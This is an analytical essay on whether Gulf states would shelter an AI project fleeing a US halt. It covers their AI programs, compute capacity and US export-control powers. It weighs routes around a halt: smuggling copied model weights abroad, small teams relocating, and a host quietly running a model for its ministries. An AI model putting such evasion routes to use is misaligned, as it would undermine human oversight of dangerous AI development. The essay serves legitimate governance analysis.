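# Would the UAE, Saudi Arabia or Qatar Shelter an AI Project Fleeing a US Halt?

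## The three states and the offer they would face

The United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Qatar are Gulf monarchies that rely largely on oil and gas income and have spent heavily on artificial intelligence in recent years. All three depend on American chips for their most advanced computing and on the United States for much of their defense. They also have money, cheap electricity and very short chains of command, which makes them plausible places for an AI company to go if its government told it to stop.

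Suppose the United States, alone or with allies, orders an advanced AI project to stop. A *halt* here means any binding order, law or agreement that an AI project stop training or developing more capable systems. A *fleeing project* is a company or team that tries to continue abroad the work that a halt forbids at home. A host state *shelters* a fleeing project if it lets the project work on its territory and resists demands to stop it. A government that admits a team of researchers but closes their laboratory as soon as the United States asks has not sheltered them.

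The scenario is hypothetical. Zalayat (2026), in *We Will Export Data Instead of Oil*, surveys the AI programs of all three states, and Hancock (2026), in *Saudi’s Humain turns to outside investment*, reports on how the Saudi and Emirati programs raise money. The American companies in both accounts work in the Gulf with Washington's consent, and neither author mentions a project that sought refuge from an order at home. This is weak evidence that no project has done so, since neither author was looking for such requests and a project would be unlikely to make one publicly. What these states own and who runs it are on record, but how they would respond to a fleeing project has to be inferred.

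### What a project would bring, and what it would need

An AI project runs on *compute*, the chips, servers and electricity it uses to train and run its models. Builders usually state the size of a data center as the power it can draw, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts). A data center can draw many megawatts and still be of little use for training a large model if it was built to store photographs and run payroll software. Training a large model takes advanced AI chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell series, and the United States controls their export. A seller generally needs an *export license*, which is permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, to send a controlled item to a named recipient abroad.

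Training produces *model weights*, the numbers that make up a finished model. Whoever holds the weights can run the model on suitable hardware. The weights are computer files, so a team could copy them and take them abroad far more easily than it could move a building full of servers.

*Sovereign AI* is a state's aim to control its own compute, data, models and expertise. Zalayat says this aim is central to all three Gulf programs, and quotes the UAE's economy minister, Abdulla bin Touq Al Marri, who in 2025 compared spending on AI with spending on defense. A fleeing project could supply models and expertise. It could not easily supply chips, because its own would presumably be in American data centers, subject to the order it was fleeing.

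A host could offer three levels of shelter, which differ in what the project may do once it arrives. A state could well agree to one and refuse another.

In the lightest grade of shelter, the host issues visas and a business license, and the researchers go on writing code and testing ideas. The host would not need to supply any controlled chips. It would gain skilled people, and Zalayat lists an acute shortage of them among the main weaknesses of the Gulf programs.

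A more serious form of shelter is to hold the project's model weights and run an existing model. This also takes advanced chips, though usually far fewer than training does, and the number grows with the number of users. This step is hard to undo because a host that later gave in and expelled the team might keep a copy of the weights. The project would also have reasons to hesitate. Zalayat describes a growing Western worry that Gulf governments could exploit models and data stored on their soil, and says this may deter companies from keeping sensitive weights there.

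The heaviest grade is hosting a large new training run, which requires many thousands of advanced chips working together for weeks or months at a site with enough power and cooling. This would most plainly defeat the purpose of a halt, because it would produce a more capable system. It would also be the hardest to hide, because outsiders can follow the construction of sites this large by satellite and the manufacturers know roughly where they shipped the chips.

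### Who would decide

In all three states, a handful of people would decide whether to shelter the project. Alexander (2026), in *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War*, sees this as a strength because highly centralized monarchies can make large decisions quickly. Alexander also acknowledges that relying on the judgment of a few officials and royals sometimes leads to wasted capital or sudden policy reversals. A fleeing project might therefore get a quick decision that is later reversed.

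The central company in the UAE is G42, which Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan formed in 2018. It has developed language models and AI applications and invested in data centers. Sheikh Tahnoon, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, controls G42, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Zalayat adds that he oversees both AI development and the security and intelligence services, with little separation between them. When the cost of AI outgrew what G42 could raise, it joined with Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds), to form MGX, an investment company that aims for a $100 billion portfolio. G42 and MGX together own Khazna, which operates most of the UAE's data centers.

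The same man would therefore consider a request for shelter both as head of the business that would house the project and as the official who must weigh the damage to relations with Washington. The president would presumably make the final decision. G42's ownership could also change. Hancock cites a Bloomberg report that G42 executives have held preliminary talks with US companies about selling a majority stake. With an American majority owner, G42 could hardly take in a project that a US order had stopped.

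Saudi Arabia's counterpart is Humain. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who is also prime minister, launched it in May 2025 as a company owned by the Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. He chairs the fund, and in the launch statement PIF (2025) also named him chairman of Humain. Zalayat describes Humain as a closed system directly subordinate to the crown prince, through which Riyadh wants to control the whole AI chain, as the national oil company, Aramco, does for Saudi oil. In October 2025 PIF (2025) announced a non-binding plan for Aramco to take a significant minority stake in Humain, with the fund keeping the majority, and Alexander writes that Humain has since merged with Aramco's AI arm. These changes don't reduce the crown prince's control, so a project that asked Humain for shelter would in effect be asking him.

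Foreign AI companies already have a lawful way to settle in Saudi Arabia through Humain. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, has said that its planned venture fund, worth $10 billion or more, will invest only in companies that commit to using Saudi data centers for part of their computing or to establishing a workforce in the country, Hancock reports. A fleeing project that asked for the lightest grade of shelter would be seeking terms close to those Humain already intends to offer companies in good standing.

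Qai, Qatar's national AI infrastructure company, is the youngest of the three states' AI bodies and has the least defined goals. The Qatar Investment Authority, the state's sovereign wealth fund, launched it in December 2025, and Zalayat describes its task as managing the whole field from one organization. Until then, Qatar had worked mostly through Ooredoo, a semi-governmental telecommunications company that has been building a regional cloud business. Qatar has also invested in Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. Presumably the emir would decide whether to shelter a project, and Qai would find the space and the machines.

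### What is working and what is only planned

All three states have announced far more computing capacity than they have running. Alexander cites the Gulf Data Center Association, an industry body, which counted about 1 GW of data center capacity installed or under construction across the Gulf at the end of 2024, most of it for ordinary cloud computing. The UAE and Saudi Arabia each had about 40% of the total, or roughly 400 MW, and Qatar had 10%, or roughly 100 MW. For comparison, Alexander cites an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the United States had around 15 GW of compute for AI alone at the start of 2026.

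#### The UAE

The UAE has the largest single plan. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi, with G42 leading a group of American partners and a first phase of 1 GW. The original design was one site of about 26 square kilometers. The Straits Times reported in September that Emirati officials began to revise the design after Iran attacked data centers in the Gulf in March 2026, and that four of the people who spoke to Reuters expect a network of sites across the country instead. G42 said work was progressing as planned. Reuters could not establish how close the officials were to a final design, so the 5 GW is best read as a goal with no settled location or date.

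The first phase is firmer. Stargate UAE is a 1 GW cluster costing about $30 billion, and its first 200 MW were due to start during 2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in the research group's directory of large data centers, still listed the working capacity as zero in its update of November 23, 2026. Epoch AI projects that the first two buildings will supply 200 MW in December 2026 and that the full gigawatt will follow around January 2028. The latest satellite image in the entry is a year old and shows two partly finished buildings, with no clear sign of others. Epoch AI based the December date partly on a comparison with a similar data center in Ajman, another of the emirates, which had fallen more than a year behind schedule. The first buildings may be about to open, but nobody outside the project seems to have confirmed it.

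These 200 MW would be a large addition to what the UAE already runs. Epoch AI equates them to about 253,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, an older model that analysts use as a common yardstick. Zalayat counts 35 computing centers in the UAE, and Hancock cites an estimate from the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal of around 50 watts of data center capacity per person. For a population of ten or eleven million, that is very roughly 500 MW, counting data centers of every kind.

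#### Saudi Arabia

Some Saudi capacity figures cover the whole country and others only Humain, so they are easy to confuse. According to Hancock, official Saudi data put the kingdom's total data center capacity at 467 MW in the first quarter of 2026, up from 68 MW in 2021. *Saudi Arabia's AI race puts power infrastructure to the test* (Al-Kinani, 2026) gives the same figure but dates it to early 2023. Hancock's date is much more likely, because the industry count at the end of 2024 was only about 400 MW, even with unfinished buildings included.

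The national target is 3 GW by 2030 and 6.9 GW by 2034, according to Al-Kinani, and the growth to 2030 may require another 2.5 to 5 GW of electricity generation. Humain's own target is 1.9 GW by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034. The company told Bloomberg in late summer 2026 that it was still on schedule despite the war with Iran.

Far less of Humain's plan exists so far. Telecompaper's *AMD, Cisco and Humain say Saudi AI infrastructure goes live* reports a working installation with chips from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, but gives no figure for its power. Hancock's *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (2026) describes a second program, with Nvidia, that covers about 27,000 chips and up to 84 MW in several phases, the first due in the last quarter of 2026. Of this capacity, 50 MW is for an American customer that The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing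 plan* (2026) does not name. Builders have started on a further 100 MW at Oxagon, an industrial city on the Red Sea, according to NEOM's *HUMAIN partners with DataVolt* (2026). MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) shows that another 100 MW in Riyadh had only reached the tender stage in October. Elon Musk and Humain also announced a 500 MW data center in November 2025.

US export approvals can fall far short of a company's plans. One day that month, Humain said it intended to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. Hours later, the Commerce Department authorized exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to Humain, and the same number to G42.

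#### Qatar

Qatar has much less computing capacity. Zalayat, writing in January 2026, counts five computing centers there and expects them to reach at most about half a gigawatt by the end of the decade. The closest figure for operating capacity is the industry count for the end of 2024, which implies about 100 MW but includes unfinished sites. The Nvidia chips Qatar had installed by January 2026 were from an older generation than Blackwell.

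#### What this leaves for a fleeing project

Any of the three states could offer the lightest grade of shelter immediately, and each probably has enough machines to run an existing model for a modest number of users. A large training run would be harder to host, because the sites that could hold one are mostly unfinished and much of the best capacity is already taken. Epoch AI lists OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, as the user of Stargate UAE, and more than half of Humain's new Nvidia program is for the unnamed American customer. A host would have to evict a company that was obeying the halt to make room for one that was not. The exception is a halt that applies to one of these tenants, which would already have chips, staff and a contract in the Gulf and would need its host only to keep supplying power.

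### The possible answers

A Gulf government could refuse if it judged that the damage to its relations with Washington would outweigh anything one project could bring. It could shelter the project if it judged that models and expertise of this quality almost never become available and that it had been trying to acquire them for years. Or it could bargain, perhaps by admitting the researchers, keeping their models switched off, and asking the United States what it would offer for their return.

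Which of these is most likely depends on five factors. The first is whether Washington can stop the chips already in the Gulf or only keep new ones from arriving. The second is military protection, which has mattered more since Iranian missiles and drones began hitting Gulf states in 2026. The third is money, which could make defiance more or less likely, because great wealth lets a state pay for defiance but also gives the United States something to freeze. The fourth is how each state has acted under past US pressure. This is the closest thing to direct evidence, although no earlier US demand is known to have involved a prize like this. The fifth is the kind of halt. A ruler who would defy an order that bound only American companies might obey an agreement that China had also signed, because no rival power would then offer chips or protection.

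## The case that they would refuse

The case for refusal is that a leading AI company probably could not get out of the United States in working order, and that a Gulf government would have little reason to risk its American partnerships for whatever did get out. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, a February 2026 post by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues the first point in detail. It covers any company that wants to leave because it is unhappy with American politics, including one that objects to rules meant to prevent a catastrophe. A halt would be the extreme case of such rules. The second point is an extension of the post, which has little to do with the Gulf.

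### What the company would have to move

To be free of US control, a company would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property, which for an AI developer mostly means model weights and training methods. The US government could freeze or switch off anything the company left behind. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* objected that a company could rent American data centers from Europe instead of owning any. That might get around a tax or a labor law, but not a halt, because the data centers' American owners would have to obey the order too.

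The chips are the hardest to move. Under the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces, taking a controlled chip out of the country is an export even if the company still owns it, and the president can change the list of controlled items at will. Smuggling would not help much. Redwood Research points out that smugglers often move chips in batches of a few thousand, but a leading company would need to move millions out of data centers that the government can easily watch.

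The main obstacle to moving money and intellectual property is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president block transactions and freeze assets in a declared emergency. It applies where a foreign party has an interest, and a company could hardly set up in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh without dealing with foreign parties.

A president can use either power without a vote in Congress, and people who defy such orders can go to prison. Nationalizing the company would be harder, since by precedent a president cannot take private property without the consent of Congress. Redwood Research therefore expects that the government could stop AI developers from leaving some time before it could take them over. A company also could not leave secretly, because hundreds or thousands of employees would have to agree to go. Any bank, shipping company or cloud provider that helped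 them would also be breaking the law.

### What would be left of it

The company could still abandon its American assets and send its people abroad with whatever private money they had. Redwood Research thinks it would then lose its competitive position unless it was already extremely far ahead. Microsoft, Amazon and Google supply most of the computing that leading developers use, and almost all of their AI data centers are in the United States. The company would struggle to buy replacement chips, because Washington could threaten to cut manufacturers off from American equipment and software if they sold to the company.

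Changing the company's nationality would not help either. In *The Global Compute Cartel*, an investor who blogs as karimalmansour concludes that a chip designer could not escape export controls by transferring its designs to a company in Abu Dhabi, because export law depends on where the technology originated, not on the owner's nationality. The same reasoning should apply to an AI developer that registers in the Gulf and keeps using American chips.

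The company would also lose its American investors and banks. A Gulf host could probably replace the investors. Sovereign investors worldwide put $66 billion into AI and digital infrastructure in 2025, and Gulf funds contributed the most, according to *The Gulf sovereignty paradox*, an analysis of the region's AI strategies. The banks would be harder to replace, because nearly every major international bank wants to keep doing business in the United States.

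This part of the argument has a gap when applied to a halt, because Redwood Research compares the departing company with American rivals that keep working. If a halt stops those rivals too, a company that moves abroad with only a tenth of its chips could still be ahead of them within a year or two. The argument is much stronger if the US orders only one project to stop, or if developers in China are free to continue.

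### Whether Washington would use its powers

Redwood Research compares a leading AI company leaving the US to the weapons manufacturer Lockheed Martin announcing a move to Canada. It expects the White House, security officials, Congress and most of the public to support stopping the AI company from leaving. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called AI dominance a national security imperative, and the Biden administration had used similar language about keeping chip production in the US.

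One LessWrong reader asked how this argument fits with a president who was going out of his way to allow chip sales to China while data centers went up in the Middle East. The post's author accepted this as weak evidence of a more permissive administration, but argued that letting a company leave is different. Chip sales bring profits, jobs and tax revenue to the United States, while a departing company takes them away. Officials can defend chip sales as a way to make the world rely on American companies, a defense that doesn't apply to letting a company move its headquarters abroad. They can also stop chip sales later, but would find it very hard to bring a company back.

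The last of these reasons seems the strongest. The first is weaker in the Gulf than elsewhere, because a rich host could spend its own money to benefit particular Americans. Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026) describes President Trump's approach to chip exports there as transactional and partly aimed at enriching himself. If that is right, a Gulf ruler might hope to buy an exception.

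Events since February mostly support Redwood Research. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputes the reasons for the order but says the company will comply immediately. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours. This was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, sees the episode as the start of a licensing system in practice.

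The order shows that the executive can act fast and that a company whose people and servers are in the United States will obey. It is weaker evidence that the government would apply such controls consistently. The government and Anthropic were already in a bitter dispute over military use of the company's models, and Rozenshtein notes that officials reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable abilities.

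### Why the host would say no

If part of the project reached the Gulf anyway, the host would be getting researchers with few chips, frozen accounts and possible criminal charges, and it would be risking partnerships that already work. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* describes American approval as a continuing condition of many Gulf AI projects, so the United States could retaliate with controls it already has. It could stop issuing export licenses, or remove Emirati companies from the list of recipients that a July 2026 BIS rule allows to buy advanced chips without a license. G42 has already given up its partnerships with the Chinese company Huawei as a condition of getting American chips and investment.

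The partnerships are still growing. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, reports new agreements between OpenAI and Abu Dhabi's government, sovereign investors and energy companies. Regional funds are also reportedly discussing whether to join a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. A ruler who sheltered a rival of OpenAI, or a group that had broken away from it, would endanger his own investments.

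Redwood Research expects Washington to pressure friendly governments as well as hostile ones. The US has threatened allies to make them enforce chip restrictions against China, and it used secondary sanctions, which penalize foreign firms that deal with a sanctioned party, to make European companies comply with its measures against Iran. The Gulf states also rely on American military protection, which gives them a further reason for caution.

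When Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon in early 2026, British officials worked on proposals to attract it, including a larger London office and a second stock listing, according to Engadget's *The UK government reportedly wants Anthropic to expand its presence in London*. Neither proposal would have moved the company out of the US. This is weak evidence of how a friendly state would treat a fleeing project, because Anthropic was not under a halt and had not asked for refuge, but it suggests that a US ally would first try to profit from such a quarrel without taking a side.

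Some analysts think the Gulf states have more freedom than this. The Middle East Institute's *AI, the Gulf, and the US* argues that they could still pursue their AI ambitions without Washington, though the process would be longer, more complicated and involve Beijing. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* stresses that American firms also depend on Gulf energy and capital, so retaliation would hurt both sides. These factors make defying Washington less damaging, but a ruler would still need a reason to do it.

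The reason would have to be the project itself. In the LessWrong discussion, the original poster suggested that a company close to human-level AI might make its new host more independent of the United States, and named Saudi Arabia as a possible destination if the financing was there. A reader replied that a company with something that powerful would never get to leave, because the US government could take its servers first, and that a company without it would have nothing that could shift the balance of power in its host's favor. This objection works well against a company that moves openly, but less well if the valuable thing is a file that someone has already copied.

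### Researchers who leave without their company

Most of Redwood Research's argument depends on the project being large. A team of thirty people does not need to move millions of chips or coordinate thousands of employees, and its departure might not make the news. In the discussion of the post, its author conceded that American staff can probably move abroad, including to foreign companies. A reader had brought up Mistral, a French developer whose founders and many of whose staff came from Meta and Google DeepMind, with no objection from the US government. The author replied that such people cannot take the intellectual property, the money or enough chips, and that a mass exodus would provoke a response, unlike a trickle of departures.

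Many researchers would have somewhere else to go. According to an article in Lawfare, up to 70 percent of technical staff at leading American laboratories are foreign-born. Some are now citizens or permanent residents, but an order like June's, which shut foreign employees out of their own company's models, would give the rest a good reason to leave.

Redwood Research doubts that people could compete with American companies using only what they remember. Under a broad halt, a team that fled would not have to compete with them, and it could start from a model that anyone can download, as the UAE did when it built K2 Think on Qwen, a Chinese model. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda that covers how a halt might work, warns that better algorithms may greatly reduce the compute needed for dangerous AI, so inspectors would have to monitor more and more of it. A small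 team is therefore a weak threat in the first months of a halt but becomes a more serious one later.

The nearest precedent comes from China. Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, moved its office from Beijing to Singapore in July 2025, and Meta announced in December that it would buy the company. Chinese authorities reviewed the sale, reportedly barred the two founders from leaving China, and in April 2026 ordered the parties to undo it, although Manus employees had already joined Meta (Gordon, *China’s decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal*, 2026). By August Manus had cancelled the sale and resumed independent operations (CNA, *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal*, 2026).

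So a home government can reach a company that has formally left. But China was trying to stop a sale, and it did not stop Manus from working. China also had the founders within its borders, and it routinely bars people from leaving during an investigation. US authorities generally need a criminal charge or a court order to keep someone in the country. A team already in Doha when the halt came would be much harder to reach than Manus was.

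The argument that the project could not reach the host country mostly fails for the lightest grade of shelter. The host's remaining reason to refuse is fear of American displeasure, which may be modest if the host has only issued some visas.

### A copy of the weights

The second grade of shelter, in which the host holds a project's weights and runs its model, is a closer call. Redwood Research considers it obvious that taking the weights abroad would be illegal. One reader doubted this, with some justification. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the control category that would have covered weights came from a Biden-era rule, which BIS rescinded in May 2025. IEEPA also exempts "informational materials", and a lawsuit filed on June 23, 2026 against the Anthropic order relies on that exemption.

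These doubts would probably not protect anyone who took the weights abroad after a halt. The halt could directly forbid taking them, and Commerce showed in June that it can restrict a named model by letter, without public rulemaking. Lawyers disagree mainly about whether *using* a model from abroad is an export. Rozenshtein considers the weights themselves the clearest fit for export control.

The government's main difficulty would be enforcing a license requirement before a copy reached Riyadh. After that, it could use the requirement to punish the people who sent the copy, but not to get it back. Redwood Research expects the theft to be discovered, since a very capable model that appeared without a long training run would look suspicious. Discovery is likely if the host sells access to the public, but outsiders would have far less to notice if the host kept the model for its own ministries.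 For this grade, the case for refusal therefore rests mainly on what the host could lose if the United States found out.

### A company that is already there

The argument is strongest for a large training run, but it is weaker against a company that already has chips in the Gulf. Redwood Research answers that such a company could not replace those chips or add to them, and that even gradually moving staff and data centers abroad would provoke a backlash. But the US government has approved such a move, and the Biden administration's rule that companies keep at least half their compute in the United States is no longer in force.

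Even at Stargate UAE, OpenAI would struggle to keep training through a US halt. The first two buildings would hold enough chips for serious work, though only a fraction of what a leading developer uses. But OpenAI would remain an American company, with its leaders, most of its assets and presumably most of its staff within reach of US courts. Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco, which are among its partners at the site, would also have to obey the halt. To keep the training going, the UAE would need to take over the site and run it with its own engineers and any OpenAI staff who defied the order.

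It would also be doing so in plain view. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) describes a map that Iran's armed forces published to mark the site as a target. The map shows the site beside Al Dhafra Air Base, where American aircraft are stationed. An open takeover there is about the least likely form of shelter.

### A divided US government

Every step so far depends on the president wanting to stop the project. The president can block exports and transactions without asking Congress, but can also choose not to. If Congress passed a halt over the president's objections, the White House might enforce it slowly, or tell a friendly Gulf state that it would not look into the matter closely.

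The courts could also weaken the threat. AI News reports that a judge blocked the Pentagon's attempt to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the government had to appeal. Commerce later eased its own June order, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. A Gulf ruler who had watched these reversals might reasonably wait before expelling anyone.

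A Gulf ruler would have less reason to hand over a data center than to admit a team of researchers. The researchers can leave if the US president changes policy or a new one takes office, but a host that had seized American-run machines for a forbidden training run would have no easy way to repair relations with the next president.

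## The case that they would shelter it

A ruler who sheltered a fleeing project would do so for the sake of his own AI program, on which he had already spent years and many billions of dollars. The case for shelter therefore depends on what he wants from that program. Zalayat gives the fullest account of the rulers' motives but does not discuss a halt, so it is an inference that rulers who want advanced AI would defy Washington to get it.

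### What the rulers want from AI

Oil and gas pay for a political bargain in all three states. The government collects little or no tax, subsidizes living costs and employs many citizens, who in return accept that they have no say in politics. According to Zalayat, the rulers present AI as a way to sustain this bargain after demand for oil and gas declines, because it could bring in new revenue and give citizens well-paid jobs. The Saudi finance minister, Mohammed al-Jadaan, has said, "Instead of exporting oil—we will export data."

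The rulers also have less to fear from AI's effect on jobs than most governments. Alexander points out that migrants hold most private-sector jobs in the Gulf, up to 99% in Qatar, and that governments could send many of these workers home if AI replaced them. Many citizens' clerical jobs in government are also vulnerable, but the richest Gulf states could afford to support the people who lost them.

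The Gulf's largest AI projects now mostly supply buildings and electricity for models that American companies own. A fleeing project could give its host a leading model of its own to sell, and under a broad halt this might be the only leading model still improving. That is probably the largest economic benefit a host could gain from sheltering a project. But oil income is likely to decline over decades, so a ruler has time to look for a safer replacement. Many foreign customers would also be afraid to buy from a developer that was defying a US order.

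Another motive is military protection. For decades the Gulf supplied energy and the United States supplied security, as it did in the 1991 Gulf War. Zalayat argues that the rulers lost confidence in this arrangement in 2019, when Iran attacked oil facilities in eastern Saudi Arabia and Washington did not respond. They now hope that if the world economy depends on computing in the Gulf, the United States will have to defend the region. Semafor's *Gulf states bet on AI investment to secure US backing* quotes Steven Cook of the Council on Foreign Relations calling AI "the mother of all insurance policies". Semafor considered the idea untested and attributed recent US security commitments to Qatar and Saudi Arabia more to ordinary lobbying than to investment.

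The war with Iran has tested the Gulf's AI partnership with the United States, with mixed results. Phenomenal World (2026) describes the Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centers in the UAE and Bahrain as a blow to the Gulf's bet on American technology. In July, several months after the strikes, Arab News' *The AI alliance rewriting Washington's Gulf strategy* (2026) still described AI infrastructure as a growing part of the region's importance to the United States.

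Even if the insurance works, it is a poor reason to shelter a fleeing project. Washington has an interest in defending data centers that American companies use with its approval, but not a building that houses a project it has ordered to stop.

But the same dependence might protect a Gulf state from American pressure. Liloia (2025), in *How the UAE Is Betting Big on AI*, argues that allies will find it harder to question or control the UAE as it becomes more deeply involved in their AI plans. A ruler who believed this might expect Washington to complain about a sheltered project and then let the matter drop. However, Liloia is writing mainly about repression in the UAE and Emirati arms supplies to a faction in Sudan's civil war. The US government can overlook those with little harm to its own interests, but overlooking a breach of its own halt would defeat the halt's purpose.

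Sovereign AI gives a ruler a better reason to shelter the project. To explain why the Gulf states insist on it, Zalayat cites Microsoft's September 2025 decision to suspend some cloud and AI services to the Israeli military. Gulf customers saw the risk of relying on US suppliers more directly when Anthropic withdrew its two newest models in June 2026.

Both Saudi Arabia and the UAE have developed their own language models. The Technology Innovation Institute, which the Abu Dhabi government funds, gives its Falcon models away. But a host that held a fleeing project's weights would have a much more capable model that no foreign company could withdraw, whereas an American partner that supplies access to a model can also cut it off. The host would still depend on imported chips.

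### The people they lack

The best argument that the Gulf states would shelter the project is that they have money, land and electricity but lack people who know how to build leading models. Zalayat writes that this shortage has forced them to adopt technology quickly without a solid scientific base, and that foreign experts might leave in a crisis.

Rankings of the UAE support this. *The new playbook for AI leadership* (Ray, Pan and Brens, 2026), a study for the Atlantic Council, reports that the UAE came 22nd of 24 countries for concentration of AI talent in a Stanford index, and last of 20 for AI literacy in a LinkedIn index. The study also reports that the UAE did better in research, ranking 14th in 2025 by papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

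Alexander disagrees and counts human capital among the Gulf's advantages. He cites one index in which the UAE and Saudi Arabia together have 1.1% of the world's AI workforce, well above their share of its population. Boston Consulting Group counted 208,000 recent moves by AI workers between countries, 6% of them to the UAE and about 3% to Saudi Arabia. The Emirati AI minister, Omar Al Olama, claimed in early 2024 that 120,000 people in the country worked in AI or related industries, up from 30,000 two years earlier, according to Bloomberg's *UAE Backs Sam Altman's Idea to Turn Itself Into AI Testing Ground*.

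These figures are compatible with a severe shortage of top AI talent. Most of those 120,000 people presumably sell, install or adapt AI systems that someone else built, and very few would have led a large training run. Local training programs are unlikely to close this gap soon. Saudi Arabia passed its target of teaching AI skills to a million citizens within about a year, which suggests the courses were fairly basic. It also plans to train 100,000 specialists by 2030, and Rasanah's *AI Ambitions of the Gulf States* describes a Qatari skills program with a similar purpose. Graduates of these programs would still need years of experience at a leading developer, which the Gulf lacks.

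A fleeing team would bring that experience with it. Its members would already have worked together on large models and would know which methods had failed, information that developers seldom publish. They could also teach local engineers, so the host would keep some of the benefit even if it later expelled the team.

Such a team would also be less likely to leave. Alexander writes that tech recruiters reported a sharp fall in both job listings and applications after the war with Iran began, although it was too early to tell whether this would last. An ordinary foreign engineer frightened by missiles can go home, but a researcher who faces prosecution there has fewer choices, at least until Washington offers an amnesty.

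But the host state would also depend on the project's staff. Zalayat warns that the growing class of foreign specialists could unsettle the ruling families' hold on power, because sovereign AI will in practice depend on the specialists' work. A few dozen foreigners who alone understood the state's most valuable system would be an extreme case. By coming, they would also have shown that they were willing to disobey a government.

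A more serious objection is that a ruler could hire many of the same people legally. A broad halt would leave many researchers without their usual work, and Ray and colleagues write that Emirati salaries already compete with Silicon Valley's. If the halt forbade only the training of more capable systems, a Gulf company could employ these researchers to adapt existing models for hospitals, oil fields and ministries. It would gain most of their skill with little diplomatic damage. A ruler would need to shelter a project only if he wanted the forbidden work or the project's model weights.

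Sheltering a project could at first look like ordinary hiring. Since 2022 the UAE has offered a visa that lets eligible jobseekers stay for up to 120 days, and another that lets skilled foreigners sponsor themselves. Members of a fleeing team might enter one at a time under ordinary rules, and the ruler might not have to decide whether to shelter them until the US government asked him to stop their work.

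### Power without local opposition

The project would need a lot of electricity to grow, and the Gulf can supply it cheaply. In October 2025 a Saudi solar project set the second-lowest cost on record for solar power, at 1.1 US cents per kilowatt-hour, and a wind project in the same round set a record low for wind, at 1.3 cents. Alexander adds that the Gulf states can plan and build a major energy project within a few years, much faster than the United States can. Heat offsets part of the advantage, because a Gulf data center draws about 1.8 watts for every watt that reaches its computers, compared with a world average of 1.54.

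Gulf governments also face almost no public resistance to data centers, because consumers get subsidized electricity and political protest is rare. Alexander notes that local campaigns in the United States have blocked or delayed dozens of projects. *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*, from the Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington, cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed AI data centers in their area. It describes American companies exploring sites abroad, and Saudi Arabia and the UAE competing for their business.

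The absence of opposition would matter more for a fleeing project than for an ordinary data center. A government that orders a halt presumably believes the work is dangerous, and voters in a democratic host country would ask why they should accept a risk that Americans had refused. A Gulf ruler would not have to persuade voters, and could agree within days, before Washington had organized any pressure. Much would depend on the ruler's interest. Alexander points out that Kuwait has similar resources to its neighbors but fell far behind them in AI because its leaders paid less attention. A ruler would also have to consider his own safety, and might be no keener than the Americans to live near a system that its home government thought nobody could control.

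### The "regulatory sandbox"

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a conference in Dubai by video link that the UAE could be the world's "regulatory sandbox" for AI (Newman, 2024, *Sam Altman says the UAE could become a ‘regulatory sandbox’ for AI*). In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator usually lets companies try new products under relaxed rules while it watches the results. Altman argued that good rules are hard to design in a vacuum, so it would help to let people experiment with AI in a contained way and see what went wrong. Al Olama endorsed the idea two days later and said the UAE would push for it.

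Zalayat notes that critics faulted the remark for disregarding the human rights violations such experiments might involve. The critics had grounds for concern. Liloia describes a government that has long used technology to watch its citizens and target people who speak out. Ray and colleagues found that the UAE's charter on AI development is not binding, and that Dubai's AI laws for health care and driverless vehicles do not apply in its free zones, the business districts where foreign companies get special terms. Weak oversight would attract a fleeing project, since no independent regulator would be likely to stop a dangerous training run that the ruler wanted.

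Still, the remark is weak evidence that the UAE would defy a halt. Altman was seeking Middle Eastern investors for a chip venture at the time and had good reason to flatter his hosts. He also said that the world would need a unified policy to restrain future AI, and that the UAE could lead the discussion of it. If the UAE wanted that role, it would weaken its claim by sheltering a project that was fleeing such a policy.

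### Warnings that projects would move

Leahy and Alfour, in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, come closest to predicting an escape to the Gulf. They write for ControlAI, which campaigns for a worldwide prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI powerful enough to outwit and outcompete humanity. They oppose a ban on new data centers in the United States because they expect companies to get around it. Companies could improve their algorithms, get more out of existing data centers, or build new ones in countries "such as the UAE or China".

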